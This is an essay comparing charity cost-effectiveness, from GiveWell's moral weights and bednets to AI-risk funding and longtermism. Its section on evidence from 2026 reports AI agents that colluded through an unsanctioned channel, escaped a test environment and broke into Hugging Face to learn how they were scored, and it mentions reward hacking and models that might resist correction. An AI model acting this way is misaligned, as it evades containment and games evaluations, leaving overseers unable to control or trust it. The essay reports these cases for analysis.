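GiveWell uses what it calls moral weights to compare nets with programmes that raise incomes, because cost per life saved does not measure income gains. Doubling one poor person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit. According to GiveWell (2025), saving a five-year-old counts as 134 units, a newborn as 84 and a 40-year-old as 86, and preventing a year of complete disability counts as 2.3.

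No trial could produce these numbers. Until 2019 GiveWell combined its staff's opinions, which gave a value of 85 for an adult's life and 48 for a child's. It then paid IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya. They put more weight on saving lives, especially children's, than the staff had. GiveWell raised both figures to 100, and later used a survey of about 70 of its largest donors to vary them by age. It describes the result as unsatisfactory and without "a clear rationale".

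The surveys are hard to interpret. GiveWell's *Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots* reports that in 2019 about 38% of respondents chose saving children over any amount of cash offered, up to $10 million. In IDinsight's 2025 study, *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of the Kenyan sample still refused any trade. Respondents who refused may have meant that no amount of money is worth a child's life, or they may have rejected the question.

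Philosophers also disagree about how bad it is for a young child to die. The Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) calculates that a young child's life is worth 154 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year if death is bad because of all the life it takes away. The ratio falls to 33 if death matters less for someone with weak psychological ties to their own future, such as an infant. GiveWell's net models have used 116 for a child under five. Using 33 instead would cut the estimated benefit of the Ituri campaign by a little under half.

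### Why the threshold fell from 8 to 6

GiveWell compares every programme with a benchmark of about 0.003 units of value per dollar, which means doubling a very poor person's consumption for a year costs about $330. Until November 2025 the benchmark was GiveDirectly's cash programme. New research then suggested that this programme does three to four times as much good as GiveWell had thought, partly through effects beyond the recipients' own spending. GiveWell kept the benchmark near its old value and now bases it only on the extra consumption of someone living on $2.15 a day.

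GiveWell normally requires a grant to beat the benchmark by some multiple, and it lowered this threshold from 8 to 6 in the first half of 2026. Its best guess is 16 for the Ituri campaign and about 16 for the $276 million grant. The middle range for the $276 million grant is 5.4 to 20.8, so the low end is just below the threshold.

GiveWell's cost-effectiveness threshold depends on how much money it expects to have. If it ranked every available grant by cost-effectiveness and funded them from the top down, the threshold would be roughly where the money ran out, so a bigger budget lowers it. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that the lower threshold may allow about $90 million in grants this year that it might not otherwise have made. These grants do less good per dollar than those ranked above them, but they increase the total good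 done.

GiveWell may have to raise its threshold again if later budgets are smaller. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, but *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge.

If GiveWell can already pay for everything well above its threshold, the next dollar given will probably go to a programme nearer 6 times the benchmark than 16. For a programme with the same mix of benefits as the Ituri campaign, that would be about $9,900 per life saved, or four lives for the price of a $40,000 guide dog.

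GiveWell hasn't rated guide dogs, but its published weights allow a rough calculation. On the most generous estimate, a guide dog averts 1.56 DALYs, which comes to 3.6 units of value at 2.3 units per DALY. The $40,000 spent on a dog would produce 120 units at GiveWell's benchmark, so the dog is 0.03 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. GiveWell would have to lower its funding threshold to a two-hundredth of its present level to fund one.

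Even with a bigger budget, GiveWell would be very unlikely to fund a guide dog school, because it would fund cash transfers and cataract surgery long before that. GiveDirectly's cash transfers, at three to four times the benchmark, are still below the funding threshold, and they could absorb enormous sums because hundreds of millions of people are extremely poor. Cataract surgery at $1,000 per person, which GiveWell also doesn't fund, would score about 1.5 times the benchmark if its only benefit were better sight.

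The argument against funding guide dogs is their price, not a lack of proof that they help. Nobody can identify which children would have died without a net, so researchers need to compare thousands of families to detect the effect. A guide dog's help is visible in a single owner, who can now walk to the shops alone. Studies disagree about how much this improves the owner's life as a whole, but the score of 0.03 already assumes that the dog cancels the entire disability, so better evidence could hardly raise it much.

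### Deworming, where the evidence is weaker

GiveWell has sometimes recommended programmes, such as deworming, on much weaker evidence. In 2004 Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer published a trial in 75 Kenyan primary schools, in which deworming reduced absence by about a quarter. In 2015 other researchers reanalysed the data, found errors and judged the evidence on attendance weaker than it had seemed. Cochrane reviewers who pooled many trials found little or no effect of mass treatment on children's average weight or school performance. But Miguel, Kremer and others traced the Kenyan pupils some 20 years after treatment began and found that those who had received two or three extra years of deworming were earning about 13% more per hour.

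Sceptics find it hard to believe that deworming pills with no clear effect on health raise earnings decades later, and nearly all the evidence for this comes from one trial. GiveWell (2020) shared some of this doubt but estimated that treatment costs 81 cents per child per year and adds about $600 in lifetime earnings for every 100 children treated, after allowing for the chance that the effect isn't real. At that price, even a modest chance of a large benefit can justify the treatment.

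In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the earnings gain seemed to shrink between follow-ups, and GiveWell lowered its estimate by about 10%. The same year, GiveWell restricted its list of top charities to programmes in which it had high confidence, and removed the deworming charities. It still thought deworming might be among the best uses of money in some places. Deworming may therefore suit a donor who cares about expected value, but not one who insists on proven help.

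### Angus Deaton's objections

The economist Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in 2015, has argued for years that donors expect too much from randomised trials. A trial measures the average effect of a programme on the people who took part. It often doesn't explain why the programme worked, and without knowing why, a donor can't be confident it will work elsewhere. The average can also hide the fact that some people were made worse off.

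This criticism seriously weakens the case for deworming, which depends largely on evidence from one district of Kenya with unusually heavy infections. It weakens the case for nets less, because researchers have tested them in many places and biologists understand how they work. Trial results for nets may still not hold elsewhere, so GiveWell adjusts its estimates for insecticide resistance, net use and local death rates. Much of the uncertainty in those estimates comes from these adjustments.

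Deaton also has a political objection. In *The Great Escape* (2013) and a 2015 reply to Singer in the *Boston Review*, he argued that poor countries stay poor largely because of bad government, and that aid can make government worse. Rulers who depend on taxes have to offer people something in return, but they need to do this less when foreigners pay for the health service.

Defenders of bednets can reply that national malaria programmes plan and coordinate the campaigns, so the money doesn't bypass the state. Deaton might answer that the state still isn't paying for them. GiveWell expects to provide about two-thirds of the funding for net campaigns in the DRC from 2027 to 2029, and it worries that other funders may cut back in response. Its model partly accounts for this risk, but not for the political effects of a foreign charity paying for most of a country's nets. A trial of nets wouldn't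 detect those effects either.

Still, Deaton's objection would be a decisive reason not to fund free nets only if their political damage outweighed thousands of children's lives, and nobody has shown that it comes close. Lechterman, in *Being Good in a World of Uncertainty*, takes doubts about aid as a reason to judge effectiveness more broadly and to work on reforming global institutions. Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, points to South Korea, which grew rich within a generation with little help from charity. That is a good reason to fund reform as well, if a donor can find a way to bring it about, but reform won't help a family in Ituri protect a child from malaria next year.

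### Leif Wenar's charge that harms go uncounted

The philosopher Leif Wenar criticised GiveWell's calculations in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* (2024), published in *Wired*. He argues that charities advertise the lives they save but hardly mention the people their programmes hurt. For example, some families use bednets for fishing, which may deplete the fish that others depend on. GiveWell had also published reports of armed men in Nigeria attacking places that held cash for the vaccination programme. Two people died in one of these attacks, but Wenar could not find their deaths in GiveWell's calculations.

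GiveWell does count some harms. Its figure for the share of nets in use accounts for nets that people put to other purposes, and its estimate for Ituri has a line for "additional program benefits and downsides". That line gives only the combined effect, a gain of 53%, so readers of the summary can't see how large GiveWell thinks the harms are. Interviewers whom GiveWell paid to visit five provinces of the DRC heard some stories of misuse but found that people valued the nets highly.

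The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2024), points out in *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* that Wenar's argument applies just as much to official aid and long-established charities, so if it succeeds, it is an argument against development aid in general. *On Leif Wenar's Absurdly Unconvincing Critique Of Effective Altruism* goes further, saying a reader could accept every claim in Wenar's article and still think the movement does good. Pettigrew replied that neither the existence of some harm nor uncertainty about its size is enough to make giving wrong. Schliesser thinks this overlooks Wenar's argument that aid reliably benefits the people who work in it and can shift local power away from the poorest.

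The size of the harms matters most. To lower the Ituri campaign from 16 times the benchmark to the threshold of 6, uncounted harms would have to cancel more than 60% of its benefits, and to make it worse than nothing they would have to outweigh all of them. Nets that mostly hang over beds seem very unlikely to damage fisheries on that scale. Two deaths in a robbery would barely change the estimate for a vaccination programme that saves thousands of lives, although it would be reasonable to ask GiveWell to find out how often such attacks happen.

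Wenar's strongest point is that subtracting deaths caused from deaths prevented leaves out a moral difference, since many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. This difference matters more for people who get no benefit, such as a fishing village downstream or bystanders at a robbery, than for families who choose to hang a net and accept a small risk for a much larger benefit to their own children. GiveWell could answer much of the criticism by listing harms to people who get no benefit separately in its summaries, with an estimate of how many there are.

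## The cost-effectiveness case for work on AI risk

Estimates for bednets start from randomised trials. NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a trial of preventing human extinction would need several copies of the world, with a different programme in each. Funders who want to compare AI risk with malaria therefore have to break the question into parts and estimate each one.

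### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, worked out a way of doing this around 2013. A funder considers how much is at stake (importance), how little other people are already doing about it (neglectedness) and how far extra effort would get (tractability). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three so that they multiply together:

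- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In the product, "share of the problem solved" cancels and so does "percentage increase in resources", which leaves good done per extra dollar.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone, people have spent $1 billion on preventing it, and doubling that sum would remove 1% of the risk. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths is 400 million expected deaths, so removing 1% of the risk would save 4 million lives in expectation. Increasing spending by 1%, or $10 million, would then remove roughly 0.01% of the risk and save about 40,000 lives in expectation. That is about $250 per life, a twentieth of the price of saving a life with bednets.

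Neglectedness belongs in the formula because people usually take the best opportunities first. For example, according to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, extending childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the early 2000s could have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources buys about the same amount of progress. If people had already spent $10 billion on AI risk in the example above, saving a life would cost $2,500.

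*Against neglectedness* objects that this gives neglectedness too much weight. The rule of thumb ignores how steeply returns fall in a particular field, and work on some problems achieves almost nothing until every piece of the solution is in place. AI safety could well be such a problem, if a method that controls AI systems nine times out of ten is little better than no method.

The bigger weakness is tractability. Researchers can estimate it for malaria from past campaigns, but the 1% in the AI risk example is a guess, so the $250 result is no more reliable than that guess.

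### The break-even point for people alive today

A donor can put off that guess by working out how much AI work would have to achieve to match bednets. At an illustrative $5,000 per life, $1 billion given to health saves 200,000 lives. As a share of everyone alive, that is:

($1 billion ÷ $5,000) ÷ 8 billion = 0.000025, or 0.0025%

Spending $1 billion on AI risk saves as many lives in expectation as spending it on global health if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by 0.0025 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9975%. At that rate, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth up to $4 billion. This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for AI risk work.

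Other estimates are similar or higher. NunoSempere lists one answer of $3.5 billion per 0.01 points, based on the value of saving people now alive. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave $20 billion as the organisation's estimate.

The break-even point moves with the inputs:

| What changes | Cut in risk that $1 billion must achieve |
|---|---|
| Nothing: $5,000 per life, everyone dies, all lives count the same | 0.0025 points |
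| Bednets save a life for $3,700, GiveWell's estimate for Ituri | 0.0034 points |
| The next dollar to GiveWell saves a life for about $9,900 | 0.0013 points |
| Years of life count: 60 for a child saved by a net, 40 for the average person | 0.0038 points |
| The same, but the catastrophe comes in 20 years, when the average person has about 20 years left to lose | 0.0075 points |
| AI kills a tenth of the world's people instead of everyone | 0.025 points |

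The cost-effectiveness estimate changes by a factor of about six across the range of ordinary disagreements about health charities, and by a factor of ten if the catastrophe leaves most people alive.

The 40-year figure comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), by a philosopher who did much to start the study of AI risk. The paper also raises a problem for anyone who cares only about people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks very advanced AI could cure disease and ageing. If so, delaying it would also lead to deaths. On the extreme assumption that such an AI would end all deaths at once, a grant that cut the risk by 0.0025 percentage points but delayed the AI by 28 hours would do no good overall. A year's delay would need to cut the risk by nearly 0.8 percentage points to be worth it.

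In Bostrom's simplest model, if AI raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would increase the average person's expected remaining life unless the chance that it killed everyone were above about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic pointed out that, under the same model, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain to give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years, a deal almost everyone would refuse.

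Even someone who accepts Bostrom's model has reason to fund safety research that doesn't slow AI down. In his surgery analogy, a patient facing a risky operation benefits from a better surgeon as long as the wait is short. The model mostly weakens the case for campaigns for long pauses, and it implies that funders should account for the harm of delay.

Economists have long argued that governments should pay to prevent catastrophes, and two papers make this argument for AI without relying on benefits to future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, combine published estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and conclude that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of them in the next decade. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year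 is justified in most of the cases modelled.

Both papers rely on the American government's value of about $10 million per life, which is 2,000 times what a bednet donor pays to save one. At that value, spending $1 billion is justified if it saves 100 lives. An official counting only American lives could therefore approve a $1 billion programme that cut the risk by 0.00003 percentage points, about an eighty-fifth of the reduction a donor would need to justify choosing AI over bednets. The papers make a good case for public spending on AI risk, but they don't show that donors should move money out of malaria.

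### What "speculative" can mean

Critics who call AI work speculative may mean that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, or that nobody knows whether the money makes one less likely. Deworming has only the second kind of uncertainty, because researchers can measure worm infections but can't be sure that treating children raises their earnings. Work on AI risk has both kinds, and evidence about one does little to resolve the other. For example, knowing that the risk is 10% wouldn't show whether funding a research group would reduce it.

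The two unknowns trade off against each other. If the total risk is p, then $1 billion has to remove 0.0025% ÷ p of it to match bednets:

| Estimate of the risk | Probability | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | under 0.01% | more than a quarter |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 part in 150 |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | 1 part in 1,200 |
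| AI researchers, 2023 survey, median | 5% | 1 part in 2,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey, mean | 16.2% | 1 part in 6,500 |

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

The 2023 figures come from the largest survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) restates the survey's results from 1,321 researchers, who estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That wording includes futures in which people survive without control over their lives, so the chance of everyone dying should be lower. At the public event, held at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the talks was 50.5%, but people who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample.

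The superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, took part in a 2022 tournament alongside specialists. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the AI experts. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 0.03% and 1.1%. Individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates by well-known people, from LeCun's up to the 99.9% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that these people don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

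These numbers are all judgements, since there has never been an AI catastrophe to count, and answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When researchers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of percentages, with different examples, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Experts may be less suggestible, but the tournament's organisers had shown them seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. Toby Ord's widely quoted estimate of 10% for this century is the product of two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe.

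Track records give some reason to prefer the experts. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) notes that specialists have recently predicted the pace of AI progress better than superforecasters, who expected slower progress. Predicting the pace correctly doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the danger, but a forecaster who thought powerful AI was many decades away probably underestimated the risk this century as a result.

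More recent forecasts concern smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, experts put the chance of a major harmful event driven by AI by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Such an event would fall far short of extinction, so quoting these figures in an argument about human survival would be a misuse of them.

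### What the evidence of 2026 adds

The theoretical worry is that developers train AI systems on measurable rewards, which can differ from what the developers want. Shulman and Thornley give small-scale examples. One system paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, trained to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of a video game level, kept heading right after researchers moved the coin. A much more capable system with the wrong goal might learn to behave well in training and resist correction later.

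Something similar happened outside a laboratory game in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

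This is good evidence that agents will pursue a goal nobody intended, cooperate to reach it and escape the environment meant to contain them. It makes low estimates of the risk harder to defend if they relied on doubt that such behaviour would ever appear. But the agents weren't trying to hurt anyone or keep control of anything, and an agent that pursues a test score is a long way from one that could kill 8 billion people.

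METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* also examined a developer's own assessment. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of safeguards or training. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

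That finding lowers the estimate of risk from today's models but should raise concern about later ones. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, that protection weakens as they improve, and they have been improving rapidly. The finding also doesn't establish a probability. Someone who began 2026 with an estimate of 0.4% and someone who began with 10% could both reasonably have raised their estimates and still be far apart.

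### What AI safety grants have achieved

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the letter that the organisation's early grants in AI safety "felt highly speculative at the time". The grants began in 2015, when few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and mostly paid to train people and set up research centres. Berger worked on global health for years and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as colleagues thought. Continued fast progress in AI changed his mind about how likely powerful systems were to arrive soon.

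The letter's best example is MATS, a programme that trains people to do AI safety research. It received its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some students, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, admits 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger's wife joined the staff in December 2025, as the letter discloses.)

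These figures show that the grants helped to build a field, but not how many of the alumni would have gone into AI safety anyway. A programme that rejects at least 93% of applicants probably picks people who were already determined. NunoSempere suggests testing this by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for MATS, although it would be inexpensive.

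Even a good estimate of how many researchers a donation adds would not measure how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe, which is the donor's goal. GiveWell can estimate how many deaths bed nets prevent because trials measured both net distribution and deaths. No one has measured how much an extra safety researcher improves the safety of AI systems, and the researchers themselves disagree about which lines of work matter.

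Opportunities to fund AI safety work have grown recently. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger says better AI models had made it possible to test safety ideas by experiment, so the field was short of money and people rather than promising directions. This is plausible, though it comes from the organisation that chose the grants.

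### Whether safety research also speeds up AI

In Jacobin, Jacob Davis gives examples of safety research that also made AI systems perform better. They include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that raters would score highly. The second is the strongest example because it made models follow instructions, which turned them into products that companies could sell to the public.

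The worry also applies to institutions. NunoSempere points out that people from the community worried about AI were involved in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted imitators with less interest in safety. Open Philanthropy also supported OpenAI with a $30 million grant in 2017. The grant is tiny compared with what investors have put in since, so it may have changed little, for better or worse.

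Trials can show when a social programme backfires. 80,000 Hours describes Scared Straight, an American scheme that took young offenders to see life in prison. Participants committed fewer crimes than before, so the scheme looked like a success until researchers compared them with similar teenagers who hadn't taken part, whose offending had fallen further. Without a comparison group, AI safety work could also seem to succeed for years while doing harm.

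Uncertainty about whether spending will raise or lower the risk reduces its expected benefit. Suppose $1 billion has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 0.05 points and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is 0.55 × 0.05 − 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.005 points, a tenth of the hoped-for gain but still twice what is needed to break even. If the chance of a cut were 52%, the spending would not break even. Donors can improve the odds by choosing work with little commercial use, such as independent testing of companies' models. NunoSempere thinks the damage from drawing attention to AI's power may already be done, in which case further grants can't repeat it.

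Davis has better support for the claim that no one has a robust technical plan for safe AI, but a problem can be tractable before anyone knows the solution. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as certainly solving a tenth of it. By that standard, AI safety work needs only a modest chance of a useful result to count as tractable.

### Whether a trillion-dollar industry leaves AI safety neglected

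Davis also objects that AI safety can't be neglected when Anthropic alone is worth about $1.5 trillion. Much less money goes to safety. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, found that a handful of wealthy donors have given more than $1 billion in total to study or reduce existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of publications on AI are about safety, and calls the underinvestment "colossal".

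Still, AI companies could be spending a lot on safety even if it is a small share of their budgets. If Anthropic spent a thousandth of its market value on safety in a year, that would be $1.5 billion, nearly ten times Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025. Companies rarely publish their safety spending, so outsiders can't tell how crowded the field is. If returns are logarithmic and company research is as useful as grant-funded research, a donor who ignores company spending could overstate the value of a grant tenfold or more.

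When 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness, it counts only direct effort by people who are trying to solve the problem. Useful work that profit-seeking companies do along the way lowers tractability instead, because they will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Davis's point therefore still applies under this rule, but to tractability rather than neglectedness.

How much AI companies' own safety spending lowers the value of a grant depends on which work the companies do. They have strong commercial reasons to make a model follow instructions and avoid embarrassing mistakes, but weaker reasons to pay for outside scrutiny of their claims or for work on rules that would slow them and their competitors. METR's review suggests that their spending hasn't yet produced a convincing case for safety. A donor who wants to fund neglected work would probably do better by funding outside scrutiny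 or work on such rules than by funding research that a company would pay for itself.

Total spending alone is also a poor test of how neglected a cause is. The world spends about $300 billion a year on global health, according to 80,000 Hours, but that doesn't mean a village in Ituri has enough malaria nets. How neglected a cause looks depends on how narrowly it is defined. AI is among the least neglected subjects, but independent testing of AI models for deception may be among the most neglected, just as malaria nets in Ituri look more neglected than health as a whole.

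### Published estimates of cost-effectiveness

A few people have tried to put a price on reducing the risk. Since $4 billion is the most a donor should pay for 0.01 points when the alternative is bednets, their figures can go straight into a comparison:

| Estimate | Cost of cutting the risk by 0.01 points | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, technical AI safety, median | about $27 million | 150 times better |
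| NunoSempere, range | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | 3 to 2,200 times better |
| *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* | about $100 billion | 25 times worse |
| Jones, central assumptions, first dollars spent | about $840 billion | 200 times worse |

NunoSempere, who warns that all such estimates are subjective, guessed that the whole AI safety community has so far lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. They assumed a community of 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. Dividing cost by benefit gives the range in the table. Taking the worst value for every input gives $10.5 billion per 0.01 percentage point of risk reduction, which is less cost-effective than bednets. NunoSempere set the lower bound for risk reduction above zero because they think the effect can't be entirely insignificant, which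 assumes part of what a sceptic would want shown.

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* covers extinction risk in general. It assumes that spending $1 billion a year for a century would lower a 1% risk to 0.99%, and estimates a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life for people alive today. By comparison, saving a child with a bed net for $5,000 costs about $83 per year of life if the child lives another 60 years.

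The last row follows from Jones's model, which wasn't designed for donors. Jones assumes that the risk is 1%, that spending could remove up to half of it, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If this means American GDP, about $29 trillion, the first billion dollars lowers the risk by around 0.000012 percentage points. With every input at the most favourable end of Jones's ranges, AI risk spending is still about eight times less cost-effective than bednets. Jones chose cautious values to show that governments should act even on cautious assumptions, and the model doesn't account for the unusually good first opportunities that a neglected field might offer.

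The prices in the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 30,000. Different estimates of the probability of catastrophe could explain a factor of 7 to 30, since both pessimistic models use 1%, while NunoSempere puts total existential risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The rest, a factor of at least 1,000, comes from assumptions about the effect of each dollar. Commenters on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* also disagree about this effect. One recalls analyses in which AI safety saved people alive today more cheaply than GiveWell's charities do, while another doubts that past work, apart from building the field, has done any net good.

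Estimates like these tend to get worse when someone checks them. The estimated cost-effectiveness of bednets fell about fifteenfold between DCP2 and GiveWell's 2022 figure, and correcting the deworming spreadsheet cut its estimate 96-fold. If NunoSempere's median fell fifteenfold, AI safety would still be ten times as cost-effective as bednets. If it fell 96-fold, AI safety would be only about one and a half times as cost-effective. The AI safety estimate could be even further off than the deworming one, which was at least based on counts of infected children.

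## The long future and very small probabilities

The estimates in favour of AI work have so far counted only people alive today. On that basis, spending $1 billion on AI safety does more good than spending it on bednets if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by more than about 0.0025 percentage points, and nobody has shown that it does. Extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. If those lives count too, a much smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

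In its usual form, longtermism is the view that the long-run future is a key moral priority, though not necessarily the only one. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) also use this definition in *Essays on Longtermism*. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go further, arguing that the most important thing about what we do today is its effect on the far future, roughly everything more than 100 years away.

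### The argument for strong longtermism

The argument is about a society or a donor with money to spend on any cause:

1. People's welfare counts the same whenever they live.
2. The expected number of future people is vast.
3. Some things we can do now would change the chance of the world settling into a good or a bad state that lasts for an extremely long time.
4. The best option is the one with the highest expected value.
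5. So the best ways of helping the far future do many times more good than the best ways of helping people now.

Nearly all moral philosophers accept the first premise, though economists are more divided. The argument works only if this premise is almost exactly true. If welfare counted for 1% less with each passing year, a life 1,000 years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as a life today.

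For the second premise, Greaves and MacAskill offer three estimates. The smallest, 10^14 (100 trillion) lives, assumes that ten billion people live in each century for a million years and that nobody ever leaves Earth. The middle one, 10^18, corresponds to a tiny chance that people settle the solar system, without any digital minds. The main one, 10^24, also allows for conscious digital minds and for settling the galaxy. Most of the lives in totals like these come from unlikely scenarios. For example, a 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 expected lives by itself.

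The third premise addresses the natural objection that a gift's effects fade long before the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is true of some decisions. But humanity wouldn't evolve again after extinction, so preventing extinction has lasting effects. They also think a superintelligent AI, or a dictator who controlled one, could hold power for as long as civilisation lasts.

They then estimate what AI safety work achieves, admitting that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of the cases. This lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, so each $100 removes one part in a trillion. The table sets the result beside their other examples:

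| Lives saved per $100 | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Of the three, only AI work still beats bednets on the smallest estimate, by a factor of 4,000, but it also has the least evidence behind it. On these figures, its advantage depends entirely on counting future people. If only the 8 billion people now alive counted, the same $100 would save 0.008 lives, about a third of what bednets achieve.

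Some philosophers deny that extinction is bad for people who would never exist, since there is nobody for it to be worse for. Greaves and MacAskill reply that there might be a huge population of people or digital minds whether or not AI takes over, and work on AI would then affect how well those beings live. This widens the argument's appeal, but it also requires more specific assumptions than the extinction argument does, about who would exist after a takeover and whether digital minds have welfare.

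Someone could also accept that the far future matters most and still think donors may give as they like. Greaves and MacAskill answer that when the stakes are very high, the sacrifice is modest and no one's rights would be violated, people ought to choose one of the best options. Under this argument, as under Pummer's, donors who have already decided to give would only have to redirect the money.

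### The value of the future if risk stays high

David Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves, accepts the first and fourth premises for the sake of argument. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who believe humanity is in great danger have less reason than they think to put such a high value on reducing that danger.

The starting point is a simple model that Thorstad takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is:

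v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. The chance of surviving this century rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth v for this century and another 4v in expectation afterwards, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If the risk is 2% per century, cutting this century's by a tenth raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is then worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv, whatever r is, so even removing all of it adds only v.

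With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk in each, this cuts Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate of the value of surviving this century from 100 trillion lives to about 50 billion. The $100 that was worth 100 lives is now worth 0.05, twice as much as the same money spent on bednets. At a risk of 1% per century, it would be worth one life, 40 times as much as bednets.

Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermists. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth adds 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of the time, the same cut adds 4.5v. If the value doesn't grow but the programme also cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century, it adds only five-ninths of v.

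Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom had argued that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this treats the risk over a billion years as one quantity that people today can lower. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, its risk per century would need to fall below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many longtermists assume for this century.

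The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Using one of their three models, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would save years of life at $18 to $50 each. If humanity faces a 20% risk per century from all sources, and the money lowers biological risk only in this century, Thorstad's corrections raise the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100.

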